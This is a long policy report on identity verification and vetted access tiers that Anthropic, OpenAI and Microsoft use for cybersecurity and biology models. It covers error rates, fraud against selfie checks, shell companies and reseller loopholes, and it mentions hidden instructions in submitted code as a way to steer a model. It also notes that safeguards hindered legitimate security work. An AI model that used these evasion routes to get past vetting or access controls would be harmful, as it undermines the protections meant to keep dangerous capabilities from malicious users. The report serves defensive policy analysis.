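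The best product refused 10.5% of these genuine users. Three others refused between 14% and 16%, and the fifth refused 53.1%. The best product's rate is close to what NIST's limits would permit. If document inspection wrongly refuses 10% of people and face matching refuses 1% of the rest, the two steps together refuse about 11%, before any liveness errors. The 5% false-rejection rate in the earlier example of 100,000 applicants therefore looks optimistic for a single attempt. At 10.5%, the check would refuse about 10,500 legitimate people instead of 5,000.

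Anthropic's users can try again with a better photograph after a refusal, which should lower the final refusal rate for genuine users. Participants in the study could not do this because they did not learn whether a product had refused them. On the other hand, Fatima and colleagues left out people who gave up partway through, some because of technical problems. The study also had no impostors, so it cannot show whether the products that refused more genuine users were better at stopping fraud.

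One product refused Black participants and people with darker skin more often than its margin of error could explain, and another refused Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often. Two others showed no difference outside their margins, but those margins were wide. For the product with the 10.5% average, a group's refusal rate could be anywhere from 6% to 15% without counting as unequal. NIST allows face-matching errors for any one group to be at most 25% worse than the average. Applied to this product's overall refusals, that limit would be about 13%, so the study could have missed a group whose rate exceeded it.

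*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* reviews earlier work on face recognition, including a NIST report that found large demographic differences across algorithms. In DHS's first round of liveness tests, active systems made errors with 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. These differences vary so much between products that a developer needs test results for the product it uses, from people like its own applicants.

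### Forgeries, stolen identities and shell companies

Forged documents range from altered genuine cards to images of cards that never existed. Digital forgeries made up 35% of document fraud in a vendor's figures quoted by Biometric Update, up from an average of 29% in 2024. A stolen identity uses a real document or real personal details that belong to someone else. A synthetic identity combines real and invented details into a person who does not exist. Checking details against official records helps catch invented people but is less useful against a thief whose details are all correct.

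Fraudsters can also fake the selfie. In a presentation attack, they show the camera a fake, such as a mask or a video on another screen. In an injection attack, they replace the camera's feed with other footage. NIST warns that every kind of remote check, including a video call with a trained employee, is in some way vulnerable to injected or forged media.

AI-generated faces are still a minority of the fraud attempts that vendors catch. Persona (2026) analysed just over 27 million selfies that failed its checks for fraud-related reasons in the first half of the year. About 76.5% had no AI-generated content, and 86.2% were presentation attacks. Even among injection attacks, footage of real people was about three times as common as AI-generated selfies.

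Persona could count only the attacks it caught, so if good AI-generated faces are more likely to pass, they will make up a larger share of successful attacks than of this sample. The figures also count attempts rather than people, and Persona notes that some groups use bots to make hundreds of thousands of attempts. Persona's customers choose how strict their checks are, and the analysis treats every failure in the sample as fraud. The sample covers many industries, so it does not show how often people attack the checks on Claude. The evidence about those attacks is mostly anecdotal. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) reports that people in Chinese-language forums discuss using AI-generated documents to open Claude accounts but complain about the documents' quality.

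In early 2025, Persona found marketplaces selling the materials for a stolen identity as a $12 package of personal details, documents and a video selfie. Some of the people in the videos had been tricked, while others had taken money without fully understanding the purpose. The package may not work, but its price suggests that developers cannot assume false identities are expensive.

Business checks are vulnerable to shell companies, which are registered but do little or no real business. Searching the register will confirm that such a company exists, but to find out whether it does any business, a developer needs evidence such as staff, customers or several years of accounts. Requiring this evidence also counts against honest start-ups, which may have none of it. Identifying the beneficial owner helps only if the company names the real one.

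Employees can also defeat a check. NIST requires identity providers to guard against collusion by staff who can influence decisions. A human reviewer can approve a genuine applicant whom the software has refused, but can also approve a false one for a bribe.

### Identity, intent and tracing

Even an error-free check shows little about an applicant's intent, and Temoshok and colleagues exclude suitability from their guidelines at every level. The watchlist search comes closest to providing evidence about conduct, but it finds only people who are already on a list. Requiring a valid passport does not keep out citizens of an excluded country unless the developer also screens for nationality.

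The usual argument for identity checks is that people behave better when others can trace them. Temoshok and colleagues give accountability for high-risk actions, such as changing how fast a dam releases water, as one reason to verify identity. A dam has few operators, their employer knows them, and everyone can see when the water rises, but an AI developer usually has none of these advantages.

Tracing works only if the developer notices the misuse or hears about it, the name on the account belongs to the person who used it, and the authorities are able and willing to act. Suppose the developer learns of half of all serious misuse, the name is right in 80% of those cases, and the authorities act on half of the cases where the name is right. A malicious user then has a 20% chance of facing consequences. That may deter a novice with a job and a family, but it will matter less to someone in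 a country that won't cooperate or someone who expects to die in the attack.

There is little direct evidence that checks deter people, because nobody can count those who never tried. The 27 million rejected selfies show that checks don't deter everyone.

Identity checks are more reliable for enforcing bans, because a developer can recognise a banned person without knowing their intentions. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues uses them this way. OpenAI's limit of one account or organisation per person serves the same purpose, and some providers also compare a new applicant's face with those already on file. NIST allows this comparison but requires a person to review any match before the provider refuses the applicant, because the software can confuse twins or people who happen to look alike.

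Tracing and bans depend on the verified person being the one who uses the account. Otherwise, the record may lead investigators to someone whose identity was stolen or who was paid to take the check. In one case, which Antipov describes as unconfirmed, an account seller reportedly paid a villager in Indonesia to take it.

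## Vetted access tiers for cybersecurity and biology

Anthropic and OpenAI both run vetted tiers, which offer fewer refusals or a stronger model only to users who pass extra checks. A passport check can confirm a user's name, but not whether the user repairs software for a living or works in a laboratory. Both companies look for evidence of such work before they relax their safeguards on hacking and biology.

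In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models ran with safeguards off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them some extra starting access.

### How the cybersecurity programmes began

OpenAI started by checking individuals through a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI's safeguards had been hindering legitimate security work. Under the pilot, people who passed an automated identity check would meet fewer obstacles, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join a separate, invitation-only programme.

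In April OpenAI added tiers for users willing to prove they were defenders. Users in the highest tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that access should depend on "clear, objective criteria" such as identity checks, which the company hoped to automate, rather than on case-by-case decisions about who deserves it.

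In April, Anthropic gave a short list of companies access to its unreleased Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Early reports put the number of partners at about 40, but Anthropic later counted roughly 50. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before it got access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

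Anthropic was therefore selecting partners mainly by how much damage an attack on them would do. That is a sensible way to decide whom to help first, but it shows little about whether the employees who use the model can be trusted. Anthropic also did not name the new members, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. Organisations had spent two months lobbying for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

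By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. CyberScoop reported that Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. An attacker can use such a flaw until someone fixes it, so the results supported both wider access and vetting.

Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools, and a hand-picked list could not grow fast enough to include them. Its Cyber Verification Program already gave approved defenders fewer refusals on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers and added Mythos models to all of them.

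OpenAI asked for more than proof of identity. In August it split its programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, named after its suite of security products. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommended Blue as the starting point for most defenders and reserved the specially trained security models for Red. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller, an architect at the security company Illumio, called the split "a good first step".

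For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used a hand-picked list of its own. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that only a small group of "alpha testers" would get the model's full cyber abilities. The group included the US government and companies already in the trusted access programme, which OpenAI declined to name. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the safeguards. By December it had only partly done so. Blue users still get Astra's standard safeguards unless their organisation also has Red.

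### The cybersecurity tiers in December 2026

The table draws on Anthropic's applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*, and OpenAI's guidance for Daybreak. Penetration testing means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses a particular flaw.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Proof required | User limit | Target for a decision |
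|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Identity or business check, description of the work | None by default | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations only | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | As above, plus a professional record | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
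| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | As above, plus authority to test such systems and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks | 25 | None; reviewed with the US government |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Identity or organisation details, intended use | None stated | None stated |
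| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses only | Advanced security assessments and vulnerability research | Organisation details, security capabilities, intended use | None stated | None stated |

Neither company lets individuals apply for its top tier, though OpenAI says that some may have Red access as an exception. An independent researcher can therefore get help from either company with confirming a flaw, but normally not with more offensive work.

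### What Anthropic's tiers change

Claude Fable 5.2, which is public, and Mythos 5.2, which is restricted, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Approved security teams therefore get the public model with fewer blocks, rather than a more capable one, and each higher tier removes more blocks. Every tier still forbids some requests, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) and the mass destruction of data.

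The tiers also differ in the security measures that an organisation must confirm it has. For Defense Access, it must use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. It must also replace its API keys, the secret codes that let its software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, Defense users will have to stop using long-lived keys and use a form of authentication that fake login pages cannot defeat.

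Red Team Access already requires the stronger authentication, along with company accounts, organisation-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on, which lets an employer manage all its staff's logins in one place, and managed devices with malware protection.

Most of these measures make access harder to steal. Only the background checks address the character of the people who have access, and Anthropic's guide does not specify what a check must cover. It could mean a search of criminal records or a phone call to a former employer.

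Anthropic can enforce some of the other rules through its software. In Claude Console, its service for developers, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements, and both upper tiers require API keys to be switched off. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under the limit. Administrators count towards the limit, and an organisation can add only members of the team it named in its application.

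A user limit makes each approval safer by reducing the number of people Anthropic has to trust at each organisation. If one person in 10,000 is malicious, as in the earlier example, a full team of 75 would have less than a 1% chance of including one. But the limit does not cap the total number of users across the programme, and a thousand such teams would include seven or eight malicious people on average.

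The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. It may know things about an applicant that a company cannot find out, but Anthropic does not say which agency is involved, what it checks or whether it can veto an applicant. Anthropic directs most operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, to Defense Access instead, because they run these systems rather than attack them to test their security.

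### Which models Daybreak opens

OpenAI's tiers determine both which models a user may use and which of those models refuse less.

| Models | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
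| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | Existing approved customers only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals after a separate approval |

An individual with Daybreak Blue therefore gets no extra help from OpenAI's newest general models. Anthropic's Defense Access, by contrast, includes Mythos 5.2 and is open to individuals, although only for defensive work. The two companies appear to disagree about whether it is acceptable to give a strong model to someone who has a verified identity but no employer to vouch for them.

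GPT-6 Cyber has the tightest controls. OpenAI released it in November and, according to *GPT‑6 Cyber*, trained it to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. Organisations with Red access still have to apply for it separately. OpenAI verifies an organisation's security setup before granting access, and API requests must come from approved network addresses. Someone who stole a key would therefore also need to get onto the organisation's network.

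Access to Daybreak is off by default, even after approval. An administrator has to enable it for particular people or projects, and in OpenAI's Codex app the user then has to switch it on. This keeps the normal safeguards on for employees who don't need the exception and reduces accidental use. It would not stop someone who has taken over an approved employee's account, because they could use the same switch.

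OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic about what it looks for in applicants. Its reviewers consider identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. That last criterion is hard to reconcile with the objective criteria OpenAI promised in April, because two reviewers could easily disagree about how much a small company strengthens the field. OpenAI names no certificates in its guidance and warns that a purchase or contract does not guarantee access.

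### A small testing firm applies

Suppose a firm with six penetration testers wants Red Team Access. It has been in business for three years but has no industry accreditation and has never been publicly credited with finding a security flaw. Its founder must apply from a Claude Console or Claude Enterprise account, preferably with an email address at the firm's domain.

The founder first goes through Anthropic's usual identity and business checks. If the checks work, they confirm that the founder and the firm exist and give Anthropic someone to contact if a problem arises. They don't cover the five other testers, so Anthropic has to rely on the firm's own background checks for them.

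An established firm could now provide a single credential in its own name. Anthropic accepts a recognised testing accreditation, full membership of an international forum of security response teams, the authority to issue entries in CVE (the public catalogue of software flaws), or a recent credit in that catalogue. An accreditation or membership means that another body has examined the firm, while a CVE credit mainly means that someone at the firm found a flaw.

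A CVE credit may also be weaker evidence of human skill than it used to be. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. If a model can do most of the work of finding a flaw, a small team with little experience can earn the credit.

Without any of these credentials, the firm in the example needs four other things:

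- a business registration at least one year old;
- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security;
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

The age of the registration shows that nobody set up the firm recently just to apply. It does not show that the firm did any work in that year, and a patient criminal could register a company and wait. The public information is even easier to produce, since Anthropic accepts the firm's own website. It is useful mostly because a reviewer can compare the advertised services with the rest of the application.

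The certificates are evidence of competence. For example, Anthropic accepts the OSCP, whose exam requires candidates to break into practice machines, so its holders can probably use the model effectively. That ability would be just as useful to a criminal. Anthropic prefers certificates it can confirm with the issuer and usually rejects LinkedIn profiles and screenshots, which makes a false certificate harder to use. But even a genuine certificate doesn't prove that its holder still works for the firm.

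The contract, report or reference comes closest to showing legitimate work, because it suggests that a client trusted the firm with its systems. But redaction may remove the client's name, the detail a reviewer would most need to confirm it. A client reference is easier to check, because the reviewer can phone the person who gave it, but that person could be a friend of the founder.

The firm must also confirm the security measures for Red Team Access. This creates some accountability, since Anthropic can withdraw access if the firm breaks the rules. Losing access may matter far less to a shell company than to a firm with a reputation to protect and employees to pay.

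Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. If the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that in the meantime. If Anthropic refuses the application, the firm can reapply with better evidence after seven days.

The short wait helps honest applicants, but it also lets malicious ones reapply often. For Defense Access, a two-day decision followed by a seven-day wait would allow about 40 applications a year. How much that helps malicious applicants depends on whether Anthropic notices when the same people return under another company's name.

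Approval still does not automatically let the firm use the model for client work, its source of income. Anthropic's tiers cover an organisation's own systems, and offering a service to customers requires a further approval that takes about a week. OpenAI lets approved users test other people's systems with explicit permission, but forbids them to pass their access on to customers.

An in-house team at a bank must instead show Anthropic that its employer runs a serious security programme, for example with a section of the bank's annual report, and name the team's leader. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Without this approval, a test would be an illegal break-in, but Anthropic normally has only the team's word that the approval exists.

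### Biology programmes

Approval under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does not lift the safeguards on biological research, so a drug company that wants access for both security work and biology has to apply twice.

Anthropic was already vetting some biology users by hand in 2025. It checked whether their organisations were legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and protected their information, then gave these users access to models without the classifiers (automatic filters) that blocked dangerous requests. None of the checks required users to prove any skill as biologists.

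As the models improved, the blocks on unvetted users grew broader. In August 2026, Anthropic said its Fable models would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development, which left unvetted researchers in those fields with the weaker Opus models. Working biologists had more to gain from vetting than programmers, because Anthropic's public models still helped with everyday security tasks such as reviewing code.

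Anthropic created its Life Sciences Verification Program in partnership with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August. At first, the programme was open only to selected US organisations by invitation, as R&D World reported in September. Life scientists can now apply, and those who pass get access to Mythos 5.2. Neither the August announcement nor Anthropic's page on the model lists the evidence applicants need or describes the government's part in the decision.

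OpenAI has two biology programmes. One gives organisations access to GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology and drug discovery, which it launched in April for selected business customers in the United States. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that applicants had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and confine access to approved users in secure settings. Since September, eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). As with Daybreak, buying a subscription is not enough to get access, as OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states.

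The other programme covers OpenAI's general models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on behalf of their organisation. The research must also fit the organisation's mission. OpenAI may ask for more documents at any time, and the customer may use the access only for the research described in the application.

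### What counts as proof of a legitimate biologist

A security researcher can build a public record without an employer by reporting flaws, maintaining free software or passing an exam at home. Research biologists generally need no licence, and reviewers have no catalogue like CVE, the public list of known software flaws, in which to look up their useful discoveries. Their degrees and publications show past work but may be weak evidence of their present purpose. OpenAI therefore relies mainly on the institution, which employs the biologist, owns the laboratory and can supervise the work.

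Biology also differs from cybersecurity in who can give permission. The owner of a computer network can make an attack on it legitimate by authorising it, but nobody owns influenza in that sense. The closest equivalent is approval from the biologist's institution, and OpenAI limits its biology programme to "institutionally authorized" research. But the institution is judging its own staff and may want the project to succeed.

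Requiring the research to fit the institution's mission helps catch some false applications. A company that sells fish food, for example, would have trouble explaining why it needs help with human viruses. The requirement is least useful for institutes that study dangerous pathogens, where the risk is greatest, because every member of their staff has a good reason to ask almost any question about those pathogens.

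This may be why OpenAI pays so much attention to insiders. Customers must confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, that they review who has access, and that they carry out background checks where appropriate. They must also name someone to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme. If they suspect misuse or unauthorised access, they must tell OpenAI within 24 hours.

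The deadline starts only when somebody at the institution suspects something. A colleague might notice a missing sample, but would be less likely to notice a conversation on a scientist's laptop. OpenAI also makes most customers cover third-party claims that arise when their access is used in breach of the terms. This may encourage a university with assets and lawyers to supervise better, but it would do little to discourage an employee who expects the university to pay.

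OpenAI's form is for organisations, so a biologist who does not belong to one cannot apply this way. A self-employed security researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue or Defense Access. This difference is easier to justify for biologists whose work needs a laboratory than for those who only analyse published genetic data at home.

### Managed access to specialised biological tools

Like chatbots, the specialised models that researchers use to predict the structure of proteins or design new ones could help someone make a dangerous organism. These models often output a sequence of letters that stand for the building blocks of a molecule, and it may be impossible to tell from the sequence alone what the molecule would do.

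*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes checking the users of these tools. It argues that present systems cannot reliably determine whether a biological output is dangerous, so providers should also ask whether they trust the person producing it. The proposal is based on rules against money laundering, which require banks to know who their customers are because a single transfer rarely looks criminal.

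The argument for vetting users is strongest for newly designed molecules, since a filter that looks for known threats may not recognise them. The comparison with banking is less convincing on enforcement. Banks check their customers because the law requires it, and they can compare a customer's payments with the person's income or business. The provider of a protein-design tool may see only a few sequences and know little about what happens to them in the laboratory. Many of these tools are also free to download, so checks on users cannot control access to them.

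Other scientists, more than 100 of them, have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train models, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). If a model never learns from the most dangerous data, its developer may have less need to vet users. The developer would then have to vet the researchers who need the data, a smaller group but one that raises the same questions about affiliation and purpose.

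### What is known about the results

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many people or organisations have applied to these programmes, been refused or later been removed. They have also published no count of misuse by approved users, although there has been a reported case of unauthorised use of Mythos Preview.

The available figures mostly cover the programmes' size and benefits. Axios reported that by June, Anthropic had given more than 200 companies and governments access to Mythos Preview. In April, OpenAI set a target of admitting thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but it has not said whether it met that target. Other information comes from successful applicants, and companies that were refused have less reason to publicise the outcome. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that ArmorCode, a security company,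 announced its acceptance into Anthropic's programme in August.

The flaws that Glasswing partners found show that approved users can do valuable work with the model. These findings provide no evidence about whether the vetting keeps out attackers, because the partners could have found the same flaws under a programme with no checks.

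## Business-only access when the business serves the public

A developer that sells only to businesses may still serve the public, because a customer can redeploy the model by building it into a product or service that other people use. The developer's checks on the business do not cover these end users.

Suppose a developer examines and approves 200 firms. If 190 of them use the model internally and each gives 100 staff access, 19,000 people can use it. The other ten each build it into a product with a million users, so up to ten million more people can use it. At the earlier illustrative rate of one malicious person in 10,000, there would be about two malicious people among the staff of the 190 firms and about 1,000 among the users of the ten products. Stricter checks on the firms would not reduce the second figure, because all ten firms may be honest.

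How much harm those 1,000 people could do depends on the product. A tool that reads invoices and returns a total gives them very little of what the model can do, while an open chat window gives them most of it.

### What each party can see, verify and stop

When someone types a question into a travel company's chatbot, the company's software adds instructions about flights and hotels, then sends the request to a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs. There, a model from a developer such as Anthropic writes the answer.

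| Party | What it can see | Whom it can verify | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel company | The conversation, and a login or payment details if it asks for them | The end user, if it chooses to | One user or one kind of request |
| Cloud platform | The account that sent the request, and any traffic it keeps for abuse checks | The travel company | The company's access to one model or to the whole platform |
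| Developer | Often nothing, if the model runs on a cloud platform | The travel company, if it deals with the developer directly | The model's availability on the platform |

The developer sees more when it sells access directly, unless it has agreed to zero data retention, meaning it does not keep prompts and outputs. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic normally has no access to customers' prompts or outputs on Bedrock. It made an exception in June 2026 for two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers could use these models on Bedrock only if they shared their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which would keep the data for 30 days and could have staff review it, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that companies chose Bedrock because it stood between them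 and the model developers.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a different arrangement for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, although details may vary by region. AWS itself keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, may have its staff review suspicious requests, and does not share them with the developer. If AWS suspects a violation, it can email the business to ask how it uses the model, and can suspend the business for breaking the rules or failing to reply.

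This splits the knowledge needed to catch a malicious user among three companies. The travel company may know who typed a request but not recognise it as part of a cyberattack. AWS may recognise it but know only which company's account sent it. Anthropic probably knows most about how people misuse its models, but it may not see the request or know who typed it.

### Tracing misuse to one end user

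Safety identifiers are a partial remedy. The business gives each end user a fixed code, usually a scrambled version of their email address or username, and attaches it to each of their requests. OpenAI can then see that several suspicious requests came from the same person without learning the person's name. If it is confident that the person has broken its rules, it can block that code without blocking the business's other users.

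OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends identifiers but does not require them. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, however, a whole organisation can temporarily lose access because of suspicious activity if it does not identify users separately. A company with a million users therefore has a good reason to send identifiers, since one attacker, or a competitor posing as one, could otherwise interrupt its service.

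A code identifies an account with the business, though, not necessarily a person. OpenAI tells businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, but this is difficult for a business that asks only for an email address. For people who have not signed in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* allows a session code instead. A blocked user may be able to get a new code by starting another session.

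### Terms that the business passes on

Developers also try to control end users through their contracts with businesses. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow a customer to build products on Claude if the customer and its users follow Anthropic's policies. OpenAI (2025) makes customers responsible for what people do through their applications.

Most of the rules concern conduct. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires public chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI, and sets extra conditions for products that serve children. If a product gives someone personal medical advice, a qualified person must review the advice first.

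The European Union's AI Act generally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to provide firms that build on it with documentation of the model's capabilities, limits and acceptable use policy. A firm that offers a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act does not generally require the firm to identify its end users or to tell the developer who they are.

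Anthropic's commercial terms also contain no general duty to verify end users. A business must help Anthropic verify the business's identity and how it uses the service. A business can't easily follow some of the rules without knowing more about its users. For example, it may not give access to people in unsupported regions or to anyone Anthropic has banned. It can estimate a user's location from a network address, but it can't recognise a banned person unless Anthropic identifies them, and the policy mentions no list of banned people for businesses to check.

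The developer often relies on the business to check compliance, and outsiders may notice a breach first. In November 2025, the consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, an AI teddy bear, had explained how to find and light matches and had discussed sexual topics. NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI suspended the toy's maker, FoloToy. OpenAI said that it monitors its service to protect minors, but the suspension followed PIRG's report.

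PIRG later tested how easily a toymaker could sign up. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions", according to Futurism, and requested only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Anthropic also asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three platforms in under 15 minutes each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so Anthropic's extra questions did not prevent the test. The test shows how easily a new customer can build a product for children, though it does not clearly prove that Anthropic's check failed, because Anthropic permits some products for minors.

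Bans on resale have a similar weakness. Anthropic forbids customers to resell its service without approval but lets them sell products that use it. A travel chatbot is clearly a product, but a plain chat window with a new logo is harder to classify, and its seller has no reason to draw attention to it. Some sellers ignore the ban, and thieves can use keys stolen from legitimate customers without agreeing to any terms.

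Anthropic can suspend the business when it discovers a breach, even if only one of the business's users broke the rules. Anthropic's own claim for damages is generally limited to the fees the business paid over the previous 12 months, so a start-up that paid $20,000 would owe at most $20,000. This limit does not apply if an outsider sues Anthropic over prohibited use of the start-up's product. The start-up must then defend Anthropic and pay what the court awards. That could frighten a large company into supervising its users, but a company with no assets has much less to lose.

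### Why Anthropic asks who can prompt the model

Ordinary access comes with the model's usual safeguards, but a business with vetted access could offer a product that gives unvetted users a model that refuses less. Anthropic therefore divides the services and products that members of its Cyber Verification Program may want to offer into three categories.

| Category | Who operates the model | What the customer receives | Can members apply? |
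|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The approved firm's staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | Yes |
| Constrained product | The product, within limits set by the firm | Results for a defensive task, but not the model's raw output | Yes, for Defense Access with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | For example, customers who write their own prompts | Potentially anything the model will produce | Not yet |

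In a managed service, a testing firm might use Claude to search a shop's website for weaknesses and send the shop a report. The shop's owner never types a request. If 75 testers serve 1,000 clients, only those 75 operate the model, so Anthropic and the testing firm can concentrate on them.

A constrained product might scan a customer's code every night and list the flaws it finds. The customer chooses the code but can't ask for anything else, such as a program that exploits a flaw in someone else's server. An unconstrained version might add a chat window beside the list. Any customer could then request the same help as the approved firm, without passing the checks that the firm passed.

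Whether customers can prompt the model is a sensible place to draw the line because it determines whether they or the firm choose the task. A product that fixes the task partly restores the operational design domain that a general-purpose model lacks, so the safety case no longer has to rely only on who the users are.

The distinction is still imperfect. A criminal could submit code stolen from another company and receive a list of the code's weaknesses. A customer could also hide instructions in the code to direct the model without a chat window. A managed service puts staff between the client and the model, but a client could deceive them by pretending to own the website they are testing. For both categories, the firm needs to limit what the customer can ask and check that the customer has a right to the code or system.

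Anthropic approves each service or product separately. The applicant must describe how the service or product works, provide a security contact and name a company officer who signs off. For a constrained product, the applicant must also explain who uses it and how. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

Separate approvals prevent a firm from using its permission for a code scanner to launch a chatbot. But a software update can add a chat window to the scanner, and Anthropic's guide describes no regular inspection after approval. Anthropic would learn of the change only if the firm or someone else reported it, or if Anthropic noticed it in the traffic.

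Customers of another company's platform built on Claude can already seek fewer blocks by asking the platform for an enrolment link and applying to Anthropic themselves for Defense or Red Team Access. This is slower than opening an unconstrained product to all the platform's customers, but it requires the organisation whose people write the prompts to pass Anthropic's checks.

### OpenAI's separate partner programme

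By default, OpenAI bars organisations in Daybreak from reselling their access, building it into products for customers or letting outsiders use it indirectly. Those that already run a public service on OpenAI's models may use Daybreak only for their internal projects.

Firms that want to serve customers can apply to a separate partner programme. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* offers two options that closely resemble Anthropic's first two categories. A partner can put the model into a product with a bounded task and selected outputs, or provide a service in which its trained staff operate the model. OpenAI says the partner's access to the model does not transfer to the customer.

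The partners are mostly large companies with reputations to protect. The initial list in SecurityBrief UK had 28 partners, including Accenture, Cisco, IBM and Cloudflare. OpenAI can examine and supervise 28 companies far more closely than it can their customers, who may number in the thousands or more.

OpenAI's rules for products are less specific than Anthropic's. Anthropic accepts constrained products only for Defense Access, its lowest tier, while OpenAI's partners can use either Daybreak Blue or the more permissive Daybreak Red. Cisco, for example, is testing both in a product that scans AI tools for hidden threats. OpenAI lists identity verification, logging and human oversight among the possible safeguards, but which ones apply depends on the work. OpenAI does not publish a definition of a "bounded" product, so outsiders can't tell how much freedom a customer may have.

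### How registration loosened for general-purpose models

Microsoft once applied much stricter rules to businesses that wanted OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud platform. An older version of Microsoft's *Limited Access* policy restricted the models to customers who worked directly with a Microsoft account team. Microsoft approved each organisation for a use case, which the applicant chose from a form and had to keep to, and it rejected forms sent from personal email addresses.

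Under Microsoft's current *Limited access* rules, Azure customers don't have to register to use most of the models Microsoft sells. They must still register to use models that Microsoft designates as limited, and to turn off content filters or change abuse monitoring. Only customers with an account team or in an eligible programme can request those changes to filters and monitoring. Like the cybersecurity programmes, Microsoft now concentrates its checks on customers who want weaker safeguards.

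Microsoft introduced GPT-6 Astra through its Limited Access Program on 3 September 2026, but by 14 September the title of Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described the model as generally available. The original announcement quoted an executive at Replit, whose customers use AI to build software, on the company's mission to make useful intelligence "accessible to everyone". Limiting which businesses can buy a model does little to limit its end users if those businesses aim to make it available to everyone.

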